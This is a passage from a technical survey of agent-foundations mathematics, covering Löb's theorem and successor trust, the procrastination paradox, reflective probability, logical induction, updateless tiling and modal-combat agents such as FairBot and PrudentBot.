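Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, keeps PA and changes what an agent needs before it may act. In his example, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own system S. The assistant reports a proof of a sentence that would permit some action. The machine cannot act on the report alone, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass.

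Weaver adds a predicate Assert(φ), which means that there is a perfect rational justification for φ. The axioms include "capture", φ → Assert(φ), but not its converse, "release", Assert(φ) → φ. Weaver (2025) explains in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* that we are convinced no compelling argument establishes a falsehood, but that using this conviction as a step in those same arguments would be circular. The logic is also intuitionistic, so one may not assume that a sentence about assertibility either holds or does not.

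Lines 1 to 6 of Löb's proof remain valid if □ is replaced with Assert. Line 7 assumes □A → A, which is release, the principle Weaver gives up.

The extended system proves that each of its own theorems is assertible. One axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible, and capture makes that axiom assertible too. Going through a proof line by line then shows that its conclusion is assertible. Weaver also changes the rule for acting so that Assert(φ) permits any action that φ permits, which lets the machine act on its assistant's report. The machine also gets something close to coherent quantified belief. If it proves that every φ(n) is provable, then every φ(n) is assertible, and another axiom gives Assert(∀n φ(n)).

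If S is sound, the new rule is safe for conditions stated in arithmetic, because Weaver proves that the extended system then never derives a false arithmetical sentence φ, nor Assert(φ), nor Assert(Assert(φ)), and so on. Consistency of S is not enough, because if S is the consistent theory PA + □⊥, the extended system derives Assert(0 = 1), which would permit every action that 0 = 1 permits.

The designers can rely on this guarantee, but the agent cannot derive it. The axioms still hold if every sentence counts as assertible, so there is no sentence that the system can prove is not assertible. Weaver's 2025 system adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness. He proves it consistent, but it also derives the double negation of "0 = 1 is assertible". In intuitionistic logic, this only means that the system cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

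Successors that act by themselves are harder to handle than assistants, since the parent must vouch in advance for every judgement they will make. Weaver introduces constants κ_1, κ_2, κ_3, ..., each larger than the next by one. Agent i acts if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible, with Assert nested κ_i deep. A proof by the second agent provides κ_2 layers. The parent knows that whatever its system proves is assertible, which adds one layer and gives the κ_1 layers the parent needs, so every agent in the line can use the same system.

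No ordinary numbers fit these constants, because their values would have to keep decreasing forever. Weaver admits the construction is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable. Under this argument, an agent also never has to do more than activate the next one. If the goal is for somebody to press the button, each agent may be entitled to pass the task on, and they may never press it.

### Dropping introspection

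In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) gives up P3. He works with the modal logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief, where P3 becomes positive introspection: if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. He shows that the most common of these logics derive Löb's theorem once agents can express sentences about their own beliefs. Because these logics also require beliefs to be consistent or knowledge to be true, Löb's theorem makes them contradictory. Ahrenbach proposes two logics without introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ.

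This helps with belief but not with knowledge. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states, so we have proved the sentence. But in these logics agents know every theorem, so the agent does know it, a contradiction. The argument does not use introspection. Weaver's 2025 paper gives the same argument against release.

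A logic of belief can consistently drop introspection, but this is of little use to an agent that acts on proofs. For such an agent, P3 means that it can recognise a proof when it has one. It would lose P3 only if its arithmetic were as weak as Willard's.

### A probability that refers to itself

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried assigning probabilities to sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Their function P gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention P. It is coherent, meaning that the models of the axioms can be weighted so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the models where φ is true.

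One would like P to be certain of its own exact values, but *Walkthrough of definability of truth* shows that no coherent P can be. Christiano and his co-authors therefore require certainty only about open intervals. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1,

where 'φ' is the code of φ. Let G be the sentence "you assign me probability below 30%", so that G ↔ P('G') < 0.3.

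1. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain that it is below 0.3. P would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain of that, so P(G) would be 0.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

P assigns a probability of 100% to this value lying between 0.29 and 0.31, and to its lying in any narrower interval around 0.3. But it assigns a probability of 30% to the value being below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or more. This slight uncertainty about itself prevents a contradiction.

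The proof that such a P exists pairs each candidate with the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true interval statement about the candidate's values. A fixed-point theorem from topology shows that some candidate belongs to its own set, but the proof gives no way to compute that candidate.

Although the scheme is true of P, P cannot assign probability 1 to both the whole scheme and its own coherence. If it did, the three steps above could be carried out within P, and P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3. It would then also assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* extends this result from probability 1 to any positive probability. The paper's result came out of an attempt to build a system that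 gives its own reflection principle some probability and becomes stronger by repeatedly conditioning on it, and it shows that this cannot work.

### The button again

The procrastination paradox also arises in probabilistic logic. In 2014, MIRI announced Fallenstein's short report on it, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". One way to get the paradox is to have agent n press the button unless P assigns at least 90% probability to some later agent pressing it. Let q_n be the probability P assigns to "some agent after n presses".

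1. Suppose that q_{n+1} is below 0.9. P is certain of this, so it is certain that agent n+1 presses, and q_n is 1.
2. Suppose that q_{n+1} is at least 0.9. Every agent after n+1 also comes after n, so q_n is at least 0.9.
3. So q_n is at least 0.9 for every n, and nobody presses.

P can be this wrong and still coherent because it assigns probability to some models that contain nonstandard numbers. In those models, the press can come at a step later than every ordinary step.

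*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs that can toss coins. Such a program can query an oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that other program uses the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. A program might query whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle can then answer yes half the time, which is allowed because the program's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 1/2. Agents can thus predict one another and themselves. No program computes the oracle's answers, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that some strategies built on the oracle are limit-computable,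 meaning that a program can produce guesses about them that eventually stop changing. Some of these strategies approach an equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are playing.

In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an agent must press the button if there is any chance that no later agent will, and may do anything otherwise. Let b_i be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later one presses. If b_i were below 1, b_{i+1} would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent i would then press, which would make b_i equal to 1. So every b_i is 1. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent even if no agent presses, as long as it always gives probability 1 to a later agent pressing.

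In the discussion of that argument, one reader doubted that the paradox matters, since nobody can pass a task on forever in a finite world and many systems of reasoning fail on infinite problems. Fallenstein had suggested allowing only continuous utility functions, under which very late actions matter very little, as they do with discounting. This excludes some preferences that people may well have. A continuous utility function implies that, for some time t, a good civilisation that ends at t is almost as valuable as one that never ends, and not everybody would agree with that.

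Reflective oracles also make trust too easy, because an agent with an oracle can look up what its successor will do. The Vingean principle requires the agent to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

A more realistic reasoner is uncertain about the results of computations it has not finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes such a reasoner as a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount. Unlike Christiano's P, a logical inductor is computable, although far too slow to use.

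Many kinds of self-knowledge follow from this one condition. Given time, an inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, up to a small error. It also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for φ, conditional on it later assigning φ a probability above p, is at least about p. The cutoff at p has to be slightly blurred, because a sharp one would fail for some sentences that refer to their own probability. For example, φ could be the sentence "the inductor will later assign φ a probability below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so the conditional probability of φ is 0.

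An inductor that starts from the axioms of PA also learns to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols, or with up to f(n) symbols for any computable function f. But it never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction at all. The probability it assigns to that claim converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, as do the probabilities of all sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

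These guarantees hold only in the long run. An inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, and the decision to build a successor could be one of them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a post from June 2018 titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", followed two months later by a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling. Demski and colleagues describe several of the difficulties. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience whether such changes are good. Its early beliefs are almost arbitrary, which is a problem for a decision theory that relies on them. On any day it has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any of them.

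### A tiling theorem for expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's own theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility, and leave the limits on computation aside. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observation. In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to observation o with the action a that maximises

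E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and the expectation uses the agent's original probabilities. Some actions are self-modifications. To tile, the agent must never strictly prefer one of these to every ordinary action.

The simplest version of the argument compares two actions that a robot might take on observing o. In action m, the robot uses a soldering iron to alter its circuits so that it must later respond to another observation, o′, with a′. Action m* consists of the same movements but has no effect on the circuits.

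1. E(u | m) equals E(u | m*, and my response to o′ is a′). This assumes that the environment is fair, so that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it.
2. This is at most the highest value that E(u | m*, and my response to o′ is x) takes for any action x.
3. That highest value is at most E(u | m*, and my response to o′ is whichever x achieves it). Demski and colleagues call this assumption "faith in argmax".
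4. Knowing that it takes m* does not change which response to o′ the agent considers best. So "whichever x achieves it" is the response that the agent's usual rule would pick.
5. The agent is certain that it follows its usual rule, so the condition on its response to o′ adds nothing, and we are left with E(u | m*).

So m is no better than m*. The agent needs to know only the rule that will produce its later response, not the response itself, as the Vingean principle requires. The main theorem uses the same argument with assumptions about the best pair of responses.

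The assumption in step 4 can fail. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, UDT 1.0 chooses red, so it would have a reason to modify itself. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem by choosing its responses to all observations at once, and it needs only a fair environment to tile. But it settles every action in advance with a single calculation, so no agent has to trust a later one.

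Step 3 replaces the reflection principle. The agent must believe that an unknown response will turn out as well as the best response it could name today. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The expectations they use also refer to the agent's other expectations. They suggest that Christiano's framework could handle this, but P cannot be computed in practice. The theorem only covers self-modifications that force a single response, and this response can't be another self-modification, which excludes the endless chains where the procrastination paradox arises. Since all the expectations are the agent's own, an agent with badly mistaken beliefs may tile as well as one with good ones.

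Demski and colleagues have no tiling theorem for agents with limited computation. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to base updateless decision theory on logical induction produced a version they consider not very good, and no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues now build on an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's, which treats each day's full list of prices as an observation and gives probabilities to tomorrow's possible lists. Today's price of a sentence must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow. This rule still allows an agent to be certain that prices will not change tomorrow, which gives any change probability zero. They conjecture that further conditions will be enough for a tiling theorem. One is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. Another is that belief in a general statement carries over to its instances, even very long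 ones.

### Whether the obstacle matters

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, that their solutions look less suspicious, and that maximising expected value is a better description of what agents do.

By contrast, Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problems reach beyond their formalism. Later results support them on the procrastination paradox, which came back in Christiano's logic and with reflective oracles, where agents don't act on proofs. The results are different for the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since a logical inductor can trust its later beliefs to a good approximation, while a proof-based agent can't in general trust its later proofs. But nobody has turned this into a theorem about a computable agent that approves its successors, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem has to assume the step where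 the obstacle used to arise.

Some would avoid the issue by fixing the top level of a learning algorithm, so that the system never rewrites the part that has to be trusted. Demski replies that an algorithm we do not understand might produce inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. He does expect Löbian reasoning to remain important when agents have to cooperate.

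## The Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with different theories

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting a successor with the same axioms, but it helps two agents deciding whether to cooperate, because it can supply the proof each is looking for. This works even if their axioms contradict each other.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more point by defecting whatever the other does, so under the usual analysis both should defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

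In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, since they will reason alike and make the same choice. Many decision theorists reject this. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore suggested modelling the players as programs that exchange source code before the game. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that do this to each other never finish.

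Vladimir Slepnev's solution, a program now called FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues generalized this to a class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action against an opponent Z using a formula about what Z does against the agent and, in some cases, against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The formula may use "and", "or", "not" and □, and every mention of Z's actions must be inside a □. A modal agent therefore responds only to what is provable about its opponent's behavior. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it responds to how the opponent's code is written.

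If X(Z) is the sentence "X cooperates with Z", FairBot's formula is

FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB).

The simplest modal agents are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of this work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, gives the agents an oracle that determines whether a sentence is provable. It treats perfect access to the opponent's code as a limiting case of the partial knowledge that players usually have of each other.

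### Calculating who cooperates

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what is provable about the other's. We can work out what they do without searching for proofs by giving every sentence a truth value at each height 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual at each height, and □φ holds at height h if φ holds at all heights lower than h.

There are no heights below 0, so □φ holds at height 0 for every φ, including ⊥. □⊥ fails at every other height. Similarly, □□⊥ holds only at heights 0 and 1, and □^n ⊥ holds only at heights below n.

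Height h stands for the case in which PA+h is the first inconsistent system on the consistency ladder. At height 0, PA itself is inconsistent and proves everything. None of these cases is real, since every rung of the ladder is consistent, but PA cannot rule any of them out. PA+n rules out the heights below n, because its axiom ¬□^n ⊥ fails there. For the actions of modal agents, this gives two rules:

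- PA+n proves φ exactly when φ holds at every height from n upward.
- φ is actually true when it holds at all large heights.

The second rule works only if values eventually stop changing, and *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why they do. If □φ is false at some height, then φ is false at a lower one, so □φ is also false at every greater height. Each box can therefore change its value only once, from true to false, and a modal agent's action is a combination of finitely many boxes.

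The method comes from provability logic, the branch of modal logic in which □ means "PA proves". Every sentence without variables is equivalent to a combination of the sentences □^n ⊥, a theorem that Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts among the oldest results in the subject. *Provability logic* notes that a program can decide in polynomial time which sentences without variables are theorems. LaVictoire and his co-authors wrote one in Haskell that works out the result of a match between two modal agents.

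The method also works for self-referential sentences. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies it to Gödel's sentence G, which satisfies G ↔ ¬□G. At height 0, □G holds, so G fails. At height 1, □G fails because G failed at height 0, so G holds. At every greater height, □G fails for the same reason, and G holds. G therefore holds at the same heights as ¬□⊥, and PA proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

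We work out a match between modal agents from height 0 upward, because an agent's action at each height depends only on what its opponents do at lower heights. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so it cooperates at height 0 and defects from height 1 onward. In reality FairBot defects, which PA+1 proves but PA does not.

### FairBots with different axioms

Two FairBots that both use PA cooperate at height 0, as FairBot always does. If they cooperate at all heights below h, they also cooperate at h, so they cooperate at every height. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other agent cooperates. Löb's theorem guarantees that each FairBot finds such a proof, so they cannot both defect for lack of one.

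Now suppose that one FairBot uses a theory T and the other a theory U, both containing PA. Let A be the sentence "the FairBot with T cooperates" and B the sentence "the FairBot with U cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

1. A ↔ □_T B and B ↔ □_U A, from the two programs' source code.
2. □B → □_T B and □A → □_U A, because T and U contain PA.
3. □B → A and □A → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
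5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves B, so does T, and the first FairBot finds a proof of B and cooperates. Likewise, U proves A, so the second FairBot cooperates. This doesn't depend on T or U being sound, or even consistent. The shared theory doesn't have to be PA. Barasz and colleagues require only a system that satisfies Löb's theorem, can prove line 3, and proves only theorems that both T and U prove.

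A FairBot that uses PA cooperates with one that uses ZFC, although PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. FairBot only has to prove that its opponent will find a proof. The opponent acts on that proof whether or not its axioms are true, so FairBot doesn't need to trust them. A parent with a successor, by contrast, has to get from "T′ proves φ" to φ itself, which requires a reflection principle.

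Barasz and colleagues give an example in which two FairBots cooperate even though their theories contradict each other. One uses PA + □⊥, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The FairBots cooperate because both theories contain PA.

### What a false axiom costs

FairBot is unexploitable if its theory is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. A FairBot that uses the unsound theory PA + □⊥ can be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. PA + □⊥ proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates. But PA is consistent, so the opponent defects, and the FairBot gets nothing.

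The theory is consistent and the FairBot reasons correctly, but the theory proves a false Σ1 statement, which consistency alone does not rule out. The FairBot still defects against DefectBot, because PA proves that DefectBot defects and a consistent theory cannot also prove the opposite.

FairBot can safely use a theory that is not completely sound. In the discussion of *Yet More Modal Combat*, a reader suggested that it would be enough for the theory to be sound for Δ2 sentences, a class that includes every combination of statements of the form □ψ. Against modal opponents, even soundness for Σ1 sentences is enough.

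1. The opponent's action is a combination of statements □ψ. We can write any such combination as several "or" sentences joined by "and", so T proves a false "or" sentence whose parts are statements □ψ and negations of such statements.
2. Every part of this sentence is false. If one part is ¬□ψ, then a proof of ψ exists. T can check that proof, so it refutes ¬□ψ.
3. T can thus remove all the negated parts. What remains is a false Σ1 sentence, or a contradiction if every part was negated.

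So if T has no false Σ1 theorems, no modal agent can exploit a FairBot that uses it.

### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things that aren't agents behave like CooperateBot. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

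Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent if the opponent passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA's soundness and the first test make PrudentBot unexploitable. The second test excludes opponents that would cooperate with anybody, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

The second test needs PA+1 because an opponent like FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and PA never proves that a statement has no proof in PA. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot would fail the second, and so would a copy of this weaker PrudentBot. The heights show this in detail, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

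| Agent and opponent | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against its copy | C | C | C | C |
| Weaker PrudentBot against its copy | C | D | D | D |

FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot at height 0. PA+1 excludes height 0, so it proves that both agents defect against DefectBot. PA doesn't exclude height 0, so a weaker version of PrudentBot that uses PA for this check can't prove that its copy would defect against DefectBot. Two of these weaker agents therefore defect against each other.

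The weaker PrudentBot also exploits the FairBot that uses PA + □⊥. This FairBot's false axiom implies that every search for a proof in PA succeeds, so the FairBot proves that the weaker PrudentBot's tests succeed, and it cooperates. But the second test fails, so the weaker PrudentBot defects. An unsound FairBot can therefore lose to an agent that was not designed to exploit it.

One objection to the second test is that it concerns a game that is not being played. *Yet More Modal Combat* raises the worry that a real opponent might notice that DefectBot has taken PrudentBot's place and behave differently. The post proposes an agent that looks only at the actual game and uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S. The agent defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only S proves it, and defects if neither does. It exploits CooperateBot, whose cooperation is provable in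 W, but two such agents can cooperate with each other for suitable W and S.

The post lists some FairBots among this agent's partners. A reader objected that a FairBot would first have to prove that W is consistent. If the theories are PA and stronger theories in the ladder, even proving this doesn't help, because a FairBot's cooperation is a single box statement. If such a statement holds at all large heights, it holds at every height. The FairBot then behaves exactly like CooperateBot at every height, so an agent that looks only at the actual game has to treat the two alike. Barasz and colleagues proved this for the FairBot that uses PA. Any modal agent that provably cooperates with it, without considering games against other agents, also cooperates with CooperateBot.

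### PrudentBots with different pairs of theories

Let PrudentBot(i, j) be the version of PrudentBot that uses PA+i for the first test and PA+j for the second, so the original is PrudentBot(0, 1). LaVictoire found that PrudentBot(i, j) and PrudentBot(i′, j′) cooperate exactly when j > i′ and j′ > i, that is, when each agent's second theory is strong enough to prove the other's first theory consistent.

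To see why, we first let PrudentBot(i, j) play DefectBot. At height h, PrudentBot's first test requires DefectBot to cooperate at every height from i to h − 1. DefectBot never cooperates, so it passes only when there are no such heights, that is, when h ≤ i. It always passes the second test. PrudentBot(i, j) therefore cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 to i and defects from height i + 1 onward. PA+(i+1) proves that PrudentBot defects, but PA+i does not.

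PrudentBot(i, j) passes the other agent's second test only if j′ is at least i + 1, and the other agent passes PrudentBot(i, j)'s second test only if j is at least i′ + 1. If both pass, the outcome depends only on the first tests, so the agents behave like FairBots that use PA+i and PA+i′, and cooperate. If one agent fails the other's second test, the other defects. The failing agent's theory is sound, so it cannot prove that the other cooperates, and the failing agent defects too.

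PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) therefore defect against each other. Each has a second theory one step above its first, and each cooperates with its own copy. But PrudentBot(0, 1) would need PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot(1, 2) defects against DefectBot, and its second theory is only PA+1. PrudentBot(0, 100) and PrudentBot(99, 1000) cooperate because each one's second number is greater than the other's first: 100 is greater than 99, and 1000 is greater than 0.

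A stronger first theory makes an agent harder for others to check, while a stronger second theory lets it check more of the others. LaVictoire preferred to use PA for the first test and PA+N, with a large N, for the second, and he saw no simple drawback to this. Barasz and colleagues also point out that strengthening the second theory lets the agent cooperate with more partners without making it less safe. The first test alone prevents exploitation, so even an inconsistent second theory would only make every opponent pass the second test, turning PrudentBot into FairBot.

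FairBots differ in the same way. A FairBot that uses PA+n cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 to n, so it passes PrudentBot(i, j)'s second test only if j is greater than n. The original PrudentBot therefore cooperates with the FairBot that uses PA but not with the one that uses PA+1. Two FairBots of different strengths still cooperate with each other, because neither has to prove that the other's search fails.

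No theory PA+j proves that ZFC is consistent, so no PrudentBot of this kind cooperates with a FairBot that uses ZFC. A PrudentBot could use ZFC plus a strongly inaccessible cardinal for its second test, which proves that ZFC is consistent. But a modal formula about PA can't express provability in this stronger theory, so the agent would no longer be a modal agent.

### Opponents that require a stronger theory

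A weak first theory makes an agent easy for others to check, but some opponents cooperate only with agents that use a stronger one. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define an agent called WaitFairBot_K:

WFB_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1) ⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K ⊥ → X(WFB_K)).

WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The first condition is true, so leaving it out would make no difference to an opponent that can already prove it. But an opponent must prove both conditions to prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, and PA+K can't prove the first.

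WaitFairBot_K defects at heights 0 to K, whatever its opponent does. At any height h above K, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at every height from K to h − 1. The table shows WaitFairBot_1 playing three FairBots of increasing strength, with the FairBot's action first in each cell.

| FairBot's theory | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
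| PA | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PA+1 | C, D | C, D | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| PA+2 | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

The FairBot with PA+1 comes close to mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_1. It still cooperates at height 1, which makes WaitFairBot_1 cooperate at height 2. But the FairBot also takes into account WaitFairBot_1's defection at height 1, so it is already defecting by height 2, and WaitFairBot_1 soon defects too.

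A FairBot that uses PA+n cooperates with WaitFairBot_K exactly when n is at least K + 1. At height h, the FairBot cooperates if WaitFairBot_K cooperates at every height from n to h − 1.

1. If n < K, WaitFairBot_K defects at height n, so the FairBot defects from height n + 1 onward. This includes height K, so WaitFairBot_K never cooperates.
2. If n = K, the FairBot cooperates up to height K, and WaitFairBot_K cooperates at height K + 1. But the FairBot defects from height K + 1 onward because WaitFairBot_K defected at height K, so WaitFairBot_K defects from height K + 2 onward.
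3. If n ≥ K + 1, the FairBot disregards all the heights at which WaitFairBot_K has to defect. At height K + 1 both cooperate, since the FairBot has cooperated at every height so far. If both have cooperated from height K + 1 up to some height, both also cooperate at the next.

Other modal agents have the same problem as FairBots. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They omit the proof for length, but there is a short one using heights. Suppose X defects against DefectBot from height N onward, and K is at least N. WaitFairBot_K, like DefectBot, defects against everybody at all heights below K, so at height K the modal agent X plays the same move against both, which is to defect. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at height K + 1 and every later height.

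An unexploitable agent must defect against DefectBot, so every unexploitable modal agent misses a chance to cooperate with some of these opponents. CooperateBot cooperates with all of them, but any opponent can exploit it by defecting.

### Why no strength is best against every opponent

An agent cannot always avoid this by choosing a theory that is strong enough for all the opponents it is likely to meet, because different opponents can require different theories. A FairBot that uses PA reaches cooperation with the original PrudentBot but not with WaitFairBot_0, and using PA+1 instead reverses both results.

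No modal agent can get both PrudentBot and WaitFairBot_0 to cooperate. Suppose PrudentBot cooperates with a modal agent Z. Then PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot, so Z does so at every height from 1 upward. At height 0, WaitFairBot_0 defects just as DefectBot does, so at height 1 Z treats the two alike and defects against WaitFairBot_0 too. WaitFairBot_0 therefore defects, because it cooperates only if PA proves that Z cooperates with it, which would require Z to cooperate at every height.

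The same reasoning applies to any PrudentBot(i, j) and WaitFairBot_K. If j is at least K + 2, a FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) can reach cooperation with both. If j is smaller, no modal agent can. An agent's best strength therefore depends both on how much its opponents can prove about it and on how much they require it to prove about them.

A FairBot that uses a theory stronger than every PA+n still fails to cooperate with some opponents. ZFC proves that every PA+n is consistent, so a FairBot that uses ZFC cooperates with WaitFairBot_K for every K. But it fails against an opponent that cooperates if ZFC is consistent and ZFC proves that the other player cooperates. To cooperate with this opponent, the FairBot would have to prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. A FairBot that uses ZFC together with the axiom that ZFC is consistent does reach mutual cooperation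 with this opponent, but it fails against the corresponding opponent for its own theory. We can construct such an opponent for any consistent theory that contains PA.

Other obstacles to a best agent have little to do with strength. TrollBot cooperates with an agent only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards only agents that DefectBot can exploit. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal opponent, then one modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse, so neither agent does better against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues say that one should not expect to meet a TrollBot in nature, but they found no precise way to exclude such opponents. Arbital's *Modal combat* ends with a comment that the evidence suggests there is no deeply useful notion of the optimal modal agent.

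In a purely competitive game, greater strength can decide the outcome. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents in one role, some modal agent in the other role beats them all. At each height, this agent makes the choice that would have beaten its opponent at the previous height. Every modal opponent eventually settles on one choice, and the agent wins from the next height onward. A finite formula can define the agent because it can stop adjusting after a fixed height, provided that height is large enough for every opponent in the set.

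Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't help in this game. There are countably many modal agents, so some finite set of them contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as we like. The other player can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set. So neither player has a best strategy, even a random one, and the game has no equilibrium. According to the post, this is because the agents themselves are deterministic, and equilibria exist if modal agents can toss coins.

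The situation is better if the opponents are known in advance. *Modal SAT* is about finding the modal agent with the highest score against a given finite list of modal agents. The post studies this through the question of whether some agent can defect against every member of one list while getting every member of another to cooperate. A computer may need a long time to answer this question because it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knew a fast method when the post appeared.

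*Modal SAT self cooperation* adds that if such an agent exists, there is also one that cooperates with its own copy. The construction uses agents X_n that cooperate with everybody if PA+(n−1) is consistent. In reality they all cooperate, but X_n defects at heights below n. An agent with fewer than n boxes in its formula treats X_n and X_{n+1} alike, because its own actions settle before either of them begins to cooperate. The new agent cooperates with X_n, defects against X_{n+1}, and cooperates with any opponent that provably does the same. For n large enough, no agent on the lists passes this check, so the new agent treats them as the old one did, but it can use the difference in strength between PA+(n−1) and PA+n to recognise its copy.

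*Infinite modal combat some observations* shows that no agent can wait as long as necessary and cooperate with exactly the opponents that cooperate at all large heights. It describes such an agent as the holy grail of modal combat. If we could build one, we could reverse its rule to get an agent that defects against exactly those opponents. Two copies of the reversed agent could not settle on cooperation with each other, because each would then have to defect, or on defection, because each would then have to cooperate.

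## Choosing an action when the environment runs the agent

A modal agent's opponent responds to what is provable about the agent. A simpler kind of environment runs the agent's program, and the outcome depends on what the program does. The agent then only has to work out which action leads to which outcome. It can fail because its axioms prove too much about the agent itself or too little about the environment.

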